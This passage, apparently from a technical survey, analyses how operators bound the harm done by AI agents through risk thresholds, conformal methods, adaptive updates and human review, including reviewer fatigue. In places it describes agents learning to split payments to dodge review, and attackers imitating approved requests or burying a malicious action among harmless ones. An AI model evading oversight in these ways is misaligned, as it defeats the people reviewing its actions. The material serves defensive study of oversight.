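The theorems have an exception for cases that recur exactly. If an agent runs the same test command in the same state thousands of times, its operator can collect evidence about that one case. But a command becomes a different case when the state changes, as when an agent runs a deletion after someone has removed the backup.

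A weaker option is a guarantee that covers every sufficiently large group without naming the groups in advance. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the need for this with a doctor whose predictions are right for 95% of patients overall but could be wrong for every patient under 25. The paper asks whether a method could guarantee 95% accuracy in any group that makes up at least 10% of patients. One crude solution is to demand 99.5% accuracy overall. Then at most 0.5% of patients get wrong predictions, and even if they are all in one such group, they make up at most 5% of it. The paper proves that no method that guarantees 95% accuracy in every such group can produce much shorter prediction intervals than the crude solution.

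Guarantees are still possible for groups chosen in advance, which could be payments, deletions and messages, as long as the collection of groups is simple enough for the amount of data. These guarantees can't cover every group of actions that share some feature nobody has thought of.

Estimating the probability of harm for each action has a similar limit. In *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, Barber (2020) studied confidence intervals for the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. By Barber's formula, even in the simplest case, where every action has exactly a 2% chance of doing harm, 95% confidence intervals that are valid for any distribution must be at least 20 percentage points wide on average, and more data does not narrow them.

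An average does limit how many cases can be very bad. Colombo (2026) derives such a limit from Markov's inequality in *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors*. If the average chance of an unreviewed accident is 1%, at most 10% of actions can have a chance of 10% or more, and at most 2% can have a chance of 50% or more. But if payments are only 2% of an agent's actions, every payment could have a chance of 50% or more. The limit doesn't restrict how high the chance can be for the worst 1% of actions.

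All of these impossibility results depend on making no assumptions about the data. An operator who assumes that similar actions carry similar risks can rule out the altered world and estimate risks locally. *ReCIRC* (2026) keeps the average guarantee however poor its risk estimates are, and comes close to controlling the risk of individual cases when the estimates are accurate. The similarity assumption is probably least safe against an attacker, who tries to make a forged invoice look as much like a genuine one as possible.

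### Many actions in one task

A person who delegates a task usually cares whether the whole task ends without damage. If the executed-harm rate is 0.1% per action, a task of 200 actions has 0.2 expected harmful executions. If these occur independently, the chance of at least one in a task is 18%. They may instead cluster, for example when an agent misunderstands its instructions and repeats the same mistake. The expected number is still 0.2, but fewer tasks include a harmful execution and those that do include several. A 0.1% bound on the average rate per action therefore guarantees only that at most 20% of 200-action tasks include a harmful execution.

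| Executed-harm rate per action | Expected harmful executions in 200 actions | Chance of at least one, if independent | Fewest calibration actions (conformal risk control) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 | 87% | 99 |
| 0.1% | 0.2 | 18% | 999 |
| 0.01% | 0.02 | 2.0% | 9,999 |
| 0.005% | 0.01 | 1.0% | 19,999 |

To keep the chance of an accident at 1% per task, the operator therefore needs a target of about 0.005% per action and a calibration set of nearly 20,000 actions. To be 95% confident that the particular threshold chosen meets that target, the operator needs about 60,000 actions, none of them both harmful and below the threshold.

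The operator can also treat each whole task as one case, which lowers the minimum for a 1% target to 99 tasks. At 200 actions each, these tasks contain 19,800 actions, so the amount of recorded work is almost the same. But labelling may be easier, because someone can often tell that a task ended badly without judging each step.

Rates per action can also mislead when agents divide their work differently. An agent that does harm once in a task of 50 actions has a harm rate of 2%. If it splits the same work into 200 smaller actions and still does harm once, the rate falls to 0.5%, although the user suffers the same damage. *G-CARB* (2026) calls this problem a "control-unit mismatch", in which dividing by many executed actions can make the harm rate per step small while the probability of harm in the whole run stays high.

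Some harm comes from several actions combined. In an example from *G-CARB*, an agent reads a private certificate, copies its contents into a note and later sends the note to an outsider. A reviewer who labels each action separately may mark all three as harmless. The calibration set then records no harm, and the guarantee for a threshold based on it is valid only for the harm labelled in individual actions, which excludes the leak. *G-CARB* therefore tracks harm across the whole run.

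### Harms of different size

When a bound covers only how often harm occurs, losing a scratch file counts as much as losing a customer database, so a policy can meet its target by preventing many trivial accidents and allowing a few disastrous ones. The operator can prevent this by weighting each loss according to its severity, which the method of Angelopoulos and colleagues allows.

*Conformal Arbitrage* (2025) sends each question either to a language model chosen for helpfulness or to a more cautious "guardian" model, and rates the harmfulness of answers from 0 to 3. It limits the average excess severity, which is how much more harmful the chosen answer is than the safer alternative. The helpful model alone averaged 0.68. With a limit of 0.30, the system sent about 72% of questions to the guardian and kept 63% of the helpful model's accuracy at picking the answer that people had rated more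 helpful. The average stayed within the limit at every setting tested. But an average of 0.30 could come from an excess of 1 in 30% of answers or from the maximum excess of 3 in 10% of them.

Suppose the worst accident the office agent could cause is the loss of a database worth €500,000, and the firm will accept an average loss of €10 per action. The target is then 0.002% of the worst possible loss, and conformal risk control needs at least 49,999 calibration actions before it can let anything run. If the worst possible loss were a €4,800 payment, 479 would be enough. The worst possible loss determines how much data the firm needs, even if no such loss appears in that data. An accident that happens once in 20,000 actions has about a 95% chance of being absent from a calibration set of 1,000.

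Weighting also doesn't solve the problem of harm concentrated in rare fields. Rahman and colleagues tried single-threshold policies that gave extra weight to high-risk fields, but these still either exceeded the recipient budget or blocked too much of the agents' work. A weighted average is still an average, so a limit of €10 per action allows the loss of one €500,000 database in every 50,000 actions. A firm that could not survive that loss needs a fixed rule that sends every database deletion to a person, whatever its score.

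## Keeping a bound when the agent, its tools or its users change

The guarantees described so far assume that the next action comes from the same source as the calibration set, which rarely stays true for long. When a developer updates the underlying model, the agent proposes different actions, and the risk score may rank them differently. A newly connected payment tool adds a kind of action that the calibration set doesn't contain. If the firm opens its office agent to the sales team, the agent handles fewer invoices and sends more messages to outsiders, and a threshold that suited the bookkeepers may now let too many actions through without approval.

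Two other changes are harder to deal with because the policy itself causes them. Attackers who plant text in invoices can observe which requests go through and imitate those. And if large payments always wait for a person, an agent rewarded for finishing quickly may learn to split them into small ones. It can learn this without intending to evade review, because training favours whatever gets the task done. In both cases, a low score gradually stops indicating the same level of risk as it did in the calibration set.

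After each change, the simplest remedy is for the operator to escalate every action until there are enough labelled actions for a new calibration set. This works if changes are rare and the operator notices them. The other remedies need fewer new labels or react to unannounced changes, but each relies on its own assumption.

### An old threshold on new data

Kotte tested what happens when an operator keeps the old threshold. He set thresholds on one dataset to keep the error rate among released outputs at or below 10%, then applied them to another dataset, moving from news articles to social media posts or Wikipedia, and from trivia questions to questions people typed into Google. The error rate exceeded 10% in 14 of 16 runs. The other two runs met the target only because they released almost nothing. When a model with 14 billion parameters moved from news to social media, 37% of its released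 outputs were wrong.

These were very hard transfers. The models' base error rates on the new datasets ran from 40% to 84%, so any method had to withhold at least a third of the outputs, by the formula for the minimum escalation rate. Kotte's counts also include no certified threshold at a 10% target for either kind of task within a single dataset, so some of the thresholds he moved may never have had a valid bound. The tests confirm that an old threshold can fail badly on new data, but they don't show how quickly a valid bound deteriorates after a milder change, such as a minor model update.

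### Correcting for a known change

Suppose payments made up 10% of the calibration actions and now make up 40% of the agent's actions, while a payment of a given kind is as risky as before. The operator can count each calibration payment four times and every other action two thirds of a time. Each weight is a likelihood ratio, the probability of such a case in the new data divided by its probability in the old. Ryan Tibshirani and colleagues proved in 2019 that conformal prediction stays valid with such weights, as Gibbs and Candès explain in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021). If 2% of payments and 0.2% of other actions would do harm, the base harm rate rises from 0.38% to 0.92%, and the weighted calibration set reflects the new rate.

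The method requires that the ratios be known or very accurately estimated, and that the chance of harm stay the same for actions that match on every feature the policy uses. An increase in convincing forgeries violates the second condition, because payments with the same features become more likely to be harmful. The method can't handle a new tool at all, because the calibration set contains no uses of it to reweight. Even when both conditions hold, uneven weights make the calibration data less informative. By a standard formula for weighted samples, 1,000 calibration actions with the weights above are as informative as about 500 equally weighted ones.

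*Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, by Barber and colleagues (2023), requires no ratios, but its guarantee weakens as the data drift. The operator gives each past case a weight in advance, usually lower for older cases. The chance of an error is then at most α plus an allowance for drift. If cases are independent, this allowance is at most twice the weighted average of the total variation distance between each past case's distribution and the next case's. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. António Farinhas and colleagues extended the result in 2024 to bounded losses, which include the executed-harm rate.

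For example, suppose a firm has 999 calibration actions and the developer updated the model after the 800th. If the update changed the distribution by 5%, equal weights give an allowance of up to 0.8 × 2 × 5%, or 8 percentage points, so a 1% target guarantees only 9%. The firm does better to give the 800 old actions no weight, because the remaining 199 need no allowance and are still enough for a 1% target. But the firm has to know when the change happened. Otherwise it needs an outside limit on the size of the drift, and even a limit of one or two points is at least as large as the target. *ToolChain-CRC* also includes a margin for drift.

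An operator who replaces an agent with a new version has better information, because the change is in the agent itself. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) uses the records of an old agent known to be safe to decide how far a new one may depart from it. The method weights each recorded action by how much more likely the new agent is to take it than the old one was.

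Suppose the old version of the office agent deleted files in 1% of the cases where it ran short of disk space and archived them in the rest. The new version deletes files in 20% of these cases, 20 times the old rate. If one deletion in ten does harm, the harm rate rises from 0.1% to 2%. Capping that ratio at 5 would keep deletions to 5% of cases and harm to 0.5%. To enforce the cap, the system draws proposals from the new agent and randomly rejects some of those it makes too often.

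An operator who compares many caps and takes the loosest one that looks safe tends to pick one whose risk the data happen to understate. Prinster and colleagues therefore accept a cap only if the estimated risk, with a conservative adjustment, meets the target at that cap and at every stricter one. The estimates can still depend on very few events. In 1,000 old clean-up decisions, the firm would expect ten deletions and one accident. With a weight of 20, that accident alone produces the estimated harm rate of 2%, and a second one would double it.

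This method requires a safe reference agent, the probability that each version takes each action, and an unchanging environment. A firm that uses a model through another company's service may not have those probabilities. An action that the old agent never took remains forbidden at any cap, so the method can't clear a new tool. Prinster and colleagues tested it on medical question answering, choosing which data to label and designing molecules, but not on agents that use tools.

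### Adjusting the threshold after every action

Gibbs and Candès took a different approach, in which the operator doesn't have to know what changed. Their method, adaptive conformal inference, becomes stricter after each error and slightly looser after each success. They adjust the error level from which a conformal method computes its threshold. Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, adjust the decision rule directly, which for an escalation policy means the threshold:

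τ (next) = τ (now) + η × (α − loss)

As before, the loss is 1 for unreviewed harm and 0 otherwise. The step size η determines how fast the threshold moves. With a 5% target and a step of 0.01, an action that causes unreviewed harm lowers the threshold by 0.01 × 0.95, or 0.0095, and any other action raises it by 0.01 × 0.05, or 0.0005. A threshold of 0.60 therefore falls to 0.5905 after one unreviewed harm and returns to 0.60 after 19 actions without another.

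The guarantee follows from adding up these steps. After T actions, the threshold has changed by η(αT − H), where αT is the number of harms the target allows and H is the number that occurred. Once the threshold is below zero, the policy escalates everything and no unreviewed harm can occur, so the threshold can't fall more than one step below zero. If it starts at 0.60, the number of harmful executions is therefore at most 5% of the actions so far plus (0.60 + 0.01) / 0.01, or 61. The limit is 111 harmful executions after 1,000 actions (11.1%) and 561 after 10,000 (5.6%).

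This holds for any sequence of actions, including one that an attacker chooses, and requires neither exchangeability nor a good score. Gibbs and Candès bound how far the error rate can deviate above or below the target. With a 5% target and a step of 0.01, their bound is 96/T, most of which allows for too few errors. If their method starts at an error level of 5%, the error rate exceeds the target by at most 6/T.

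They tested the adaptive method on the volatility of 12 stocks, with prediction sets meant to contain the true value 90% of the time. A method with a fixed error level strayed far from 90% for some stocks, including Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis, while the adaptive method stayed within the range expected from chance alone. Stock prices are a favourable case because the true value is known the next day.

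Lekeufack and colleagues require one condition, which they call eventual safety. A sufficiently cautious setting must bring the average loss down to the target within a fixed number of steps. Escalating every action meets this condition immediately if the loss counts only unreviewed harm, but the condition can fail if the loss also counts harmful actions that reviewers approve. For example, if 10% of proposed actions are harmful and reviewers catch 80% of those, 2% of proposed actions still cause harm even when a person reviews every one, so no threshold can achieve a 1% target.

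Kotte also ran an adaptive rule on his 16 transfers and reports that it missed the target on 14 of them, whatever the step size. However, his published update formula appears to have the wrong sign. His system releases an output if its score is high enough, and the formula lowers the required score after a failure, so the system releases more. He repeats the formula in the appendix and calls it the implemented update. In eight of the 16 runs, the rule withheld at most 10% of outputs even though 43% to 73% of those it released were errors, as one would expect from a rule that loosens after failures. Neither this result nor Kotte's better results under gradual change are reliable evidence about a rule that tightens.

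*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) provides a test with the correct sign. Its agent chooses between several actions, one of which is a cautious fallback. Weaker models, called overseers, score each action, and the system adds up how far those scores differ from the scores for the fallback. It multiplies this sum by a caution weight, subtracts the product from the agent's own rating of the action, and takes the action with the highest result. The caution weight rises after a violation and falls after a harmless step, by the same formula as above.

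They tried this on MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of text adventure games in which a player can gain by lying, stealing or hurting people. The agent was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the five overseers were copies of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The table gives averages over ten runs of 100 steps in one game.

| Setting | Violation rate | Game reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always the fallback | 0.0% | 35.0 |
| Target 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
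| Target 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Target 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| No constraint | 21.5% | 54.0 |

The rates follow the targets fairly closely. Overman and Bayati attribute the overshoot at 5% to the short runs, which is plausible because the guarantee allows a larger excess early on. But the controller had two advantages that an office agent would lack. After every step, it received a judgment from another copy of Sonnet 4.5 on whether a violation had occurred. Its fallback was also the action with the fewest violations at each step, so it always had an option that counted as safe.

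### What a long-run average is worth

In the worst case, a faulty update makes every action harmful while the scores stay close to zero. The threshold starts at 0.60 and each accident lowers it by only 0.0095, so 64 harmful actions run in a row before the policy stops them. A step of 0.1 would reduce this to seven, but then a single accident lowers the threshold by almost 0.1 and may send a large share of the agent's work to reviewers at once, much like the surge of requests from driverless cars during a power cut.

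Starting the threshold at zero is safer because the policy then escalates every action at first, and the number of harmful executions can exceed 5% of all actions by at most one. Raising the threshold to 0.60 takes at least 1,200 actions at a 5% target and 6,000 at a 1% target, because the stricter target makes each upward step smaller.

Even when the rule works as intended, it lets later harmless actions offset a harmful one. If the agent pays €4,800 to a fraudster, reading 19 invoices returns the threshold to its earlier level, although the money is still lost. An attacker who knows the rule can send 19 harmless requests for every harmful one and keep the threshold in place indefinitely. Escalated actions also count as harmless, so a policy that escalates everything keeps loosening until an action runs without approval. If harm is rarer than the target, the threshold continues to rise until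 the policy escalates nothing.

A separate threshold for payments would prevent good results on invoice reading from offsetting fraudulent payments. But with 20 payments a month, the rule would need almost a month to recover from one accident, and it could adjust to a new kind of fraud only after the agent had paid some of the forged invoices.

In one simulation by Lekeufack and colleagues, the average also met its target in a run that included the kind of accident it was meant to prevent. A simulated robot crossed a busy area taken from a recorded video, and the method adjusted how strongly the robot avoided pedestrians, aiming to keep its average distance from the nearest person at two metres or more. With the smallest of four step sizes, the average was 3.3 metres, but the robot collided with someone. With the three larger step sizes, it reached its goal without a collision. These results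 come from a single scene.

Later work improves the speed of adaptation more than the kind of guarantee. Gibbs and Candès had also proved a stronger result about individual time steps, but it needed three assumptions, including that the size of the shift is known. In their follow-up, *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), they acknowledge that nobody can reasonably expect these assumptions to hold in practice, and they drop all three. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) revises past prediction errors as new data arrive, but its coverage guarantee is still a long-run average.

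A bound on the long-run average is therefore useful for frequent, small, repairable harms, such as misfiled documents, where the firm mainly cares about the monthly total. For irreversible harm, it limits how often the agent may repeat the accident but does little to prevent the first one. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that their method is poorly suited to extremely rare catastrophes.

### Bounds that hold at every moment

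In *Conformal Selective Acting*, Khosravi and Huo (2026) aim for a limit that holds at all times. They imagine a hospital whose contract allows at most 5% of its AI assistant's released answers to fail an automatic check. A cluster of failures among the first thousand answers would break the contract, however good the later answers were.

Their method runs the betting game described earlier, whose result holds at every moment, separately for each of 15 possible thresholds. In each game, the method bets that outputs scoring below that threshold fail less often than the target allows. When the wealth in a game becomes large enough, the method certifies that threshold. It releases outputs according to the loosest threshold certified so far, and releases nothing until it has certified one.

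Each of the 15 games must reach a wealth of about 490 at δ = 5%, instead of 20 for a single game, because they share one failure probability. Even at the highest stake the method permits, a 1% target would require at least 1,230 outputs below the threshold, all passing the check. The minimum for a 5% target is about 240.

The guarantee limits the failure rate among released outputs to α plus two allowances, one for drift and one that shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of released outputs. The limit is therefore loosest at the start. With probability at least 1 − 2δ, it holds at all times simultaneously. The guarantee assumes that the model and its score change only between rounds, that the failure rate never falls as the score rises, and that drift within each period is limited. An attacker who makes dangerous requests look safe violates the second assumption.

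Khosravi and Huo ran 480 streams on eight sets of questions, mostly from medicine, law, finance and mathematics, and no stream exceeded its target. On one set of medical exam questions, the model failed 31.5% of the time. With a 20% target, the method released 39% of the answers, and 11.4% of those failed. Conformal risk control also stayed within its targets on all 480 streams but released nothing in 26 of 48 settings.

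In another 100 streams, from models that continued to train during the test, the method released at least half the outputs in every setting. The researchers generated between 800 and 4,000 outputs per setting, then replayed them in shuffled order to make the streams five times as long. Shuffling removes much of the drift that continued training would cause, so these streams were probably easier than a real deployment of the same length.

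The last 160 streams presented questions in deliberately unfavourable orders, with ten streams in each of 16 settings:

| Method | Streams that exceeded the target | Settings in which it released nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Conformal Selective Acting | 0 of 160 | 9 of 16 |
| Conformal risk control | 36 of 160 | 9 of 16 |
| Learn then Test | 40 of 160 | 10 of 16 |
| Adaptive conformal inference | 135 of 160 | 0 of 16 |
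| Release everything | 160 of 160 | 0 of 16 |

Under shift, Khosravi and Huo's method refused everything in more than half the settings. Their claim that it is the only method they compared that stays within the limit without refusing everything in any setting therefore holds only for the ordinary streams. Refusing everything may well have been correct under shift, since some orders leave no threshold with enough evidence to support it. For an office agent, it would mean that people approve every action for as long as the change lasts. Adaptive conformal inference did poorly partly because it guarantees a long-run average, while the test counts any moment at which a stream exceeds its target.

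Kotte built a similar monitor and ran it on his 16 transfers. It never exceeded the 10% target because it released nothing. On easier data, with the 14-billion-parameter model and a 10% target, it released 388 of 600 extracted records, all of them correct.

### Harm that surfaces late or never

The methods that adjust during use all depend on finding out whether an action did harm. In Khosravi and Huo's experiments, a program immediately checked every output, including those the system withheld. A test suite can do this for code that hasn't been deployed. No comparable check can establish whether a €4,800 payment would go to a fraudster, and the firm may not find out until the real supplier complains weeks later.

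Overman and Bayati calculate how much such delays weaken the guarantee. If the outcome of an action arrives up to D actions late, the guarantee allows up to D more harmful executions. With a starting threshold of 0.60, a step of 0.01 and a delay of 200 actions, the number of harmful executions above the target can reach 261 instead of 61. A 5% target then guarantees only that the average over the first 1,000 actions is at most 31.1%. The extra allowance adds less to the average as the number of actions grows, but by then the agent may have a new model or new tools, and the threshold has to adapt again.

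Harm that is never discovered is worse, because the update controls only the harm that the operator observes, and waiting longer doesn't correct for the rest. If half of all accidents go unnoticed, an observed rate of 5% means a true rate of 10%. The same applies to a judge model that misses some kinds of harm. Overman and Bayati prove that random errors in the feedback average out if they neither overstate nor understate the harm on average, but a judge that systematically overlooks certain accidents doesn't meet that condition.

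Random audits can remove this bias. The operator has a person inspect a random tenth of the executed actions and counts each harm found as ten. The estimate is then correct on average, provided the inspector can recognise the harm, but it is very noisy. By the formula of Overman and Bayati, this noise adds about 12 percentage points to a bound at 95% confidence, even after 10,000 actions. That figure is pessimistic because the formula doesn't account for harm being rare, but it suggests that audits of this size can't quickly support a 1% target.

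If a reviewer refuses an action, such as a payment, it never runs, so nobody observes what it would have done. This doesn't affect the executed-harm rate, which counts every blocked action as zero, but it matters when the operator wants to recalibrate or loosen the threshold, because that requires evidence about actions that score above it. Escalated actions that reviewers approve do run, so their outcomes can supply some of this evidence. For refused actions, the operator has only the reviewer's opinion. Counting them all as harmful keeps the bound valid but makes the threshold stricter than necessary if reviewers often refuse harmless actions.

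Kotte argues that missing outcomes make some guarantees impossible. Suppose a rule must keep the error rate among released outputs below a target at every moment, under any change in the data, using only the outcomes of released outputs. An adversary can wait for the first release and make that output wrong. The error rate is then 100%, so the rule can meet the guarantee only by never releasing anything. Kotte concludes that the remedy is to observe the outcomes of withheld outputs too. But the same adversary defeats a rule that uses every outcome, because the outcome of an action is never available before the decision whether to run it. Observing every outcome lets an operator collect evidence about a threshold before any action runs under it, but that evidence is useful only if the next action still resembles the earlier ones.

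## The price of human review in theory

The bounds described so far count every escalated action as harmless and don't limit how many actions an operator can escalate. In practice, each review takes someone's time and delays the agent, and reviewers approve some harmful actions. Decision theory offers a rule for when a review is worth the time and delay, and the resulting threshold can differ greatly from the one that a risk target gives.

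### Chow's rule

The rule comes from Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), a paper on pattern recognition. A classifier minimizes its expected loss by abstaining whenever the expected loss from an error exceeds the fixed loss assigned to abstaining.

Let p be the chance that an agent's action does harm, H the cost of that harm, and c the cost of a review, including the delay. If the reviewer never makes a mistake, escalating is cheaper whenever p × H is greater than c. In the earlier example of a €2 check and a €200 mistake, that means whenever p is above 1%. If the harm costs €10,000 instead, the threshold falls to 0.02%, or one action in 5,000.

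Chow also found that each further reduction in errors requires more abstentions than the last, as *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) explains. Lowering the threshold slightly adds reviews of actions whose chance of harm is close to the threshold. Around a threshold of 1%, 100 extra reviews prevent about one accident and cost €200. Around 0.02%, preventing one accident takes 5,000 extra reviews, which cost €10,000, the same as the accident.

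### A reviewer who misses things

If the reviewer catches only a share d of harmful actions, an escalated action still has an expected harm of (1 − d) × p × H. The firm also pays c for the review, plus w, the expected cost of wrongly refusing a good action. Running the action without review costs p × H on average, so escalating is cheaper when

d × p × H > c + w.

If wrong refusals cost nothing, the threshold is c / (d × H). Anthropic measured a catch rate of 13.6% among paid testers, and at that rate a review is worth €2 only if the chance of harm is above about 0.15%. A poor reviewer should therefore see fewer actions than a good one. Wrong refusals raise the threshold. If the reviewer refuses 1% of good actions and each refusal costs €50 in lost work, w is about €0.50 and the threshold rises to about 0.18%.

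*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives a similar rule for software that reads figures from invoices and bank statements. The rule uses the chance that a field is still wrong after review instead of the catch rate in the formula above. If that chance is 0.1% for every field, a field with a smaller chance of error before review should never go to a reviewer, even if review is free, because the reviewer would introduce more errors than they removed.

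When a review isn't worth its price, the policy should refuse the action outright if the action's expected harm exceeds its value to the firm.

### Harm that reviewers approve

The catch rate also determines how useful a certified bound is. Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 actions, 100 of them harmful. The policy runs 20 of the harmful ones without review and escalates the other 80. The executed-harm rate is 0.2%, and an operator could certify it with the methods described earlier. But a reviewer who catches 13.6% of harmful actions approves about 69 of the 80, so 89 harmful actions run in total. The total harm rate is 0.89%, more than four times the certified figure and slightly below the 1% rate without oversight.

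| Catch rate (d) | Chance of harm above which a €2 review pays, for €10,000 of harm | Total harm rate when the executed-harm rate is 0.2% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.02% | 0.20% |
| 80% | 0.025% | 0.36% |
| 50% | 0.04% | 0.60% |
| 13.6% | 0.15% | 0.89% |
| 5% | 0.4% | 0.96% |

A stricter threshold barely helps when the reviewer is weak. Even if the policy escalated all 10,000 actions, a reviewer with a 13.6% catch rate would let 86 harmful ones through. The bound is still correct, but the firm's customers probably don't care about the quantity it limits, since a fraudulent payment costs the same whether or not someone approved it.

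An operator could calibrate on total harm instead, by having people review every calibration action and recording which harmful ones they stop. Conformal risk control would still apply, because escalating a harmful action can only reduce the chance that it runs. But this approach requires much more human work and assumes reviewers are equally careful no matter how many requests they get.

### Sending reviewers what they are good at

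A single catch rate hides large differences between types of action. A bookkeeper may notice a wrong account number almost every time but miss a destructive line in a long script. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) proposed learning to defer, a method that trains a model to pass cases to a person based partly on how well that person would handle them. The training objective adds the model's losses on the cases it decides to the person's losses on the cases it passes on. If the person's loss is the same on every case, the objective reduces to Chow's setting, which has a fixed penalty for passing a case on.

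Their example is a model that detects skin cancer but is poor at recognising melanomas that lack pigment. Under Chow's rule, the model would pass such cases to a doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at recognising these melanomas, the model should decide despite its uncertainty.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, prove that when all errors are equally bad and asking the expert carries no penalty, the best rule is to defer whenever the expert is at least as likely to be right as the model. They also provide a training method that treats "defer" as one more possible answer. A simple model that can't learn two groups of cases at once can then specialise in the group that the expert finds hard and defer on the other.

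For the office agent, this means ranking actions by d × p × H, the harm that a review would prevent, instead of by risk alone:

| | Supplier payment | Clean-up script |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of harm (p) | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Cost of harm (H) | €4,800 | €10,000 |
| Expected harm if it runs unreviewed | €4.80 | €30.00 |
| Catch rate (d) | 90% | 5% |
| Expected harm prevented by a review | €4.32 | €1.50 |

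If each review costs €2, the bookkeeper should review the payment but not the script, even though the script is far more dangerous. The script needs another safeguard, such as a backup or a reviewer who can read code. A policy that escalates whichever action scores highest would instead send the bookkeeper the script and let the payment through without review.

Learning d for each type of action requires records of how reviewers handled actions that turned out to be harmful, and such records are rare. In *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024) reduce the need for data by training a single model of the whole team's mistakes, which requires only one person's decision per case. They also warn against training the classifier and the deferral rule together, because the classifier then specialises and performs worst on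 the cases it usually hands over, which it has to decide itself when reviewers are away.

### Limited time and queues

If a firm's reviewers have time for only 100 reviews a day, the policy should choose the 100 that prevent the most harm. Suppose the least valuable of these prevents €9 of expected harm. Reviewing another action would mean dropping that one, so the price of a review is effectively €9, whatever the reviewer's time costs. If the reviewer catches everything, the threshold for reviewing an action that could cause €10,000 of harm rises from a 0.02% chance of harm to 0.09%.

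Alves and colleagues tested ways to assign fraud alerts to teams of nine analysts, each with a maximum workload. Their system estimates how likely each analyst is to be right about each alert, then assigns all the alerts together to minimise the total cost of errors. It reduced that cost by 8.4% on average compared with other methods. However, the analysts were simulated and their errors followed a learnable pattern, and real analysts may be less predictable.

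Requests also arrive unevenly, so under a fixed threshold reviewers fall behind at busy times and have little to do at quiet ones. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, study this problem on platforms such as Facebook, which reported about 60 billion posts a month and 15,000 reviewers in 2023, or four million posts per reviewer. Their rule sends a post to a reviewer if the loss a review could avoid outweighs the delay it would cause for other posts, which they estimate from the number of similar posts already waiting. A harmful post can do damage while it waits for review, whereas an agent's paused payment does none but holds up the rest of the task.

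In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) calculate the best policy for a language model that can pass questions to a queue of experts. In their main experiments, the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer, 0.25 for an expert's review, and 0.03 per round for each waiting question. The experts finish a question in 35% of rounds. If no more questions are coming, their formulas imply that deferring is better when the chance of error is above 31% with an empty queue, 56% with three questions waiting, and 91% with seven. The experts in this model are always right, so these thresholds would be higher if the experts caught only a realistic share of errors.

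A threshold that loosens when reviewers are busy lets riskier actions through at those times, and an attacker could choose to act then. Loosening the threshold can also break a certified bound on the executed-harm rate. An operator can keep the bound by treating the certified threshold as an upper limit and escalating more than it requires when reviewers have time to spare. Every action that runs would then also have run under the certified threshold, so the executed-harm rate can't be higher, but the agent has to wait for review at busy times.

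### When more requests cause more harm

The calculations so far assume that a reviewer's hundredth decision of the day is as good as the first. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how repeated approval requests can make reviewers less careful until review becomes reflexive. If the catch rate falls as requests increase, each new request also lowers the chance that the reviewer will catch a problem in any of the others.

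Suppose the catch rate is 80% when requests are few and falls by seven percentage points for every 1,000 requests a month. The agent again proposes 10,000 actions a month, 100 of them harmful, and the score ranks them fairly well:

| Actions escalated | Harmful actions among them | Executed-harm rate | Catch rate | Total harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 70 | 0.30% | 76.5% | 0.46% |
| 1,000 | 80 | 0.20% | 73% | 0.42% |
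| 2,000 | 90 | 0.10% | 66% | 0.41% |
| 5,000 | 98 | 0.02% | 45% | 0.56% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0% | 10% | 0.90% |

The executed-harm rate falls with every step, but total harm falls only until about 2,000 requests and then more than doubles. An operator who looks only at the executed-harm rate, which is the certified figure, would think that the policy keeps getting safer.

The turning point comes from comparing the accidents that one more request prevents with those it causes. If K harmful actions are already among the requests and each new request lowers the catch rate d by k, a request about an action with a chance of harm p prevents d × p accidents and causes K × k others. At 2,000 requests, K × k is 90 × 0.00007, or 0.0063 accidents. If each accident costs €10,000, an extra request adds €63 in harm from other actions that reviewers miss, over thirty times the €2 for the reviewer's time.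 At this volume, asking about an action does more harm than good if its chance of harm is below about 0.95%, even if the review is free.

How many actions the best policy leaves unreviewed depends on how steeply the catch rate declines as the review workload grows. But if the safest actions carry almost no risk, any steady decline makes it better to leave some of them unreviewed. Raising the threshold can then either increase or decrease total harm, so conformal risk control can no longer bound it. An operator would have to measure the catch rate at each threshold under the workload that threshold produces.

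Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated this effect with 125 actions of a coding agent, 83 of which he had labelled as needing approval or blocking. The simulated reviewer makes no mistakes in the first 25 reviews, then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further review, down to a minimum of 20%. Escalating every action let 57% of the dangerous ones through, while escalating only 64% of actions lowered that share to 42%. Turan acknowledges that this pattern follows from the assumed fatigue and isn't a finding about real people. The sample also contains a far higher share of dangerous actions than ordinary use does.

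The same simulation shows how an attacker could exploit reviewers' fatigue by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. When the policy escalated 88% of routine actions, 50 harmless actions were enough to get the malicious one approved 40% of the time. When it escalated 26%, the attack failed until the attacker used about 100 harmless actions.

Real reviewers' performance probably doesn't decline at a constant rate. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) assumes that people first improve as they warm up, then decline slowly, then quickly, and finally level off. Its system uses the number of cases a person has already handled to decide which of the remaining ones to pass to them. It was more accurate than methods that ignore fatigue, though this test also used simulated people.

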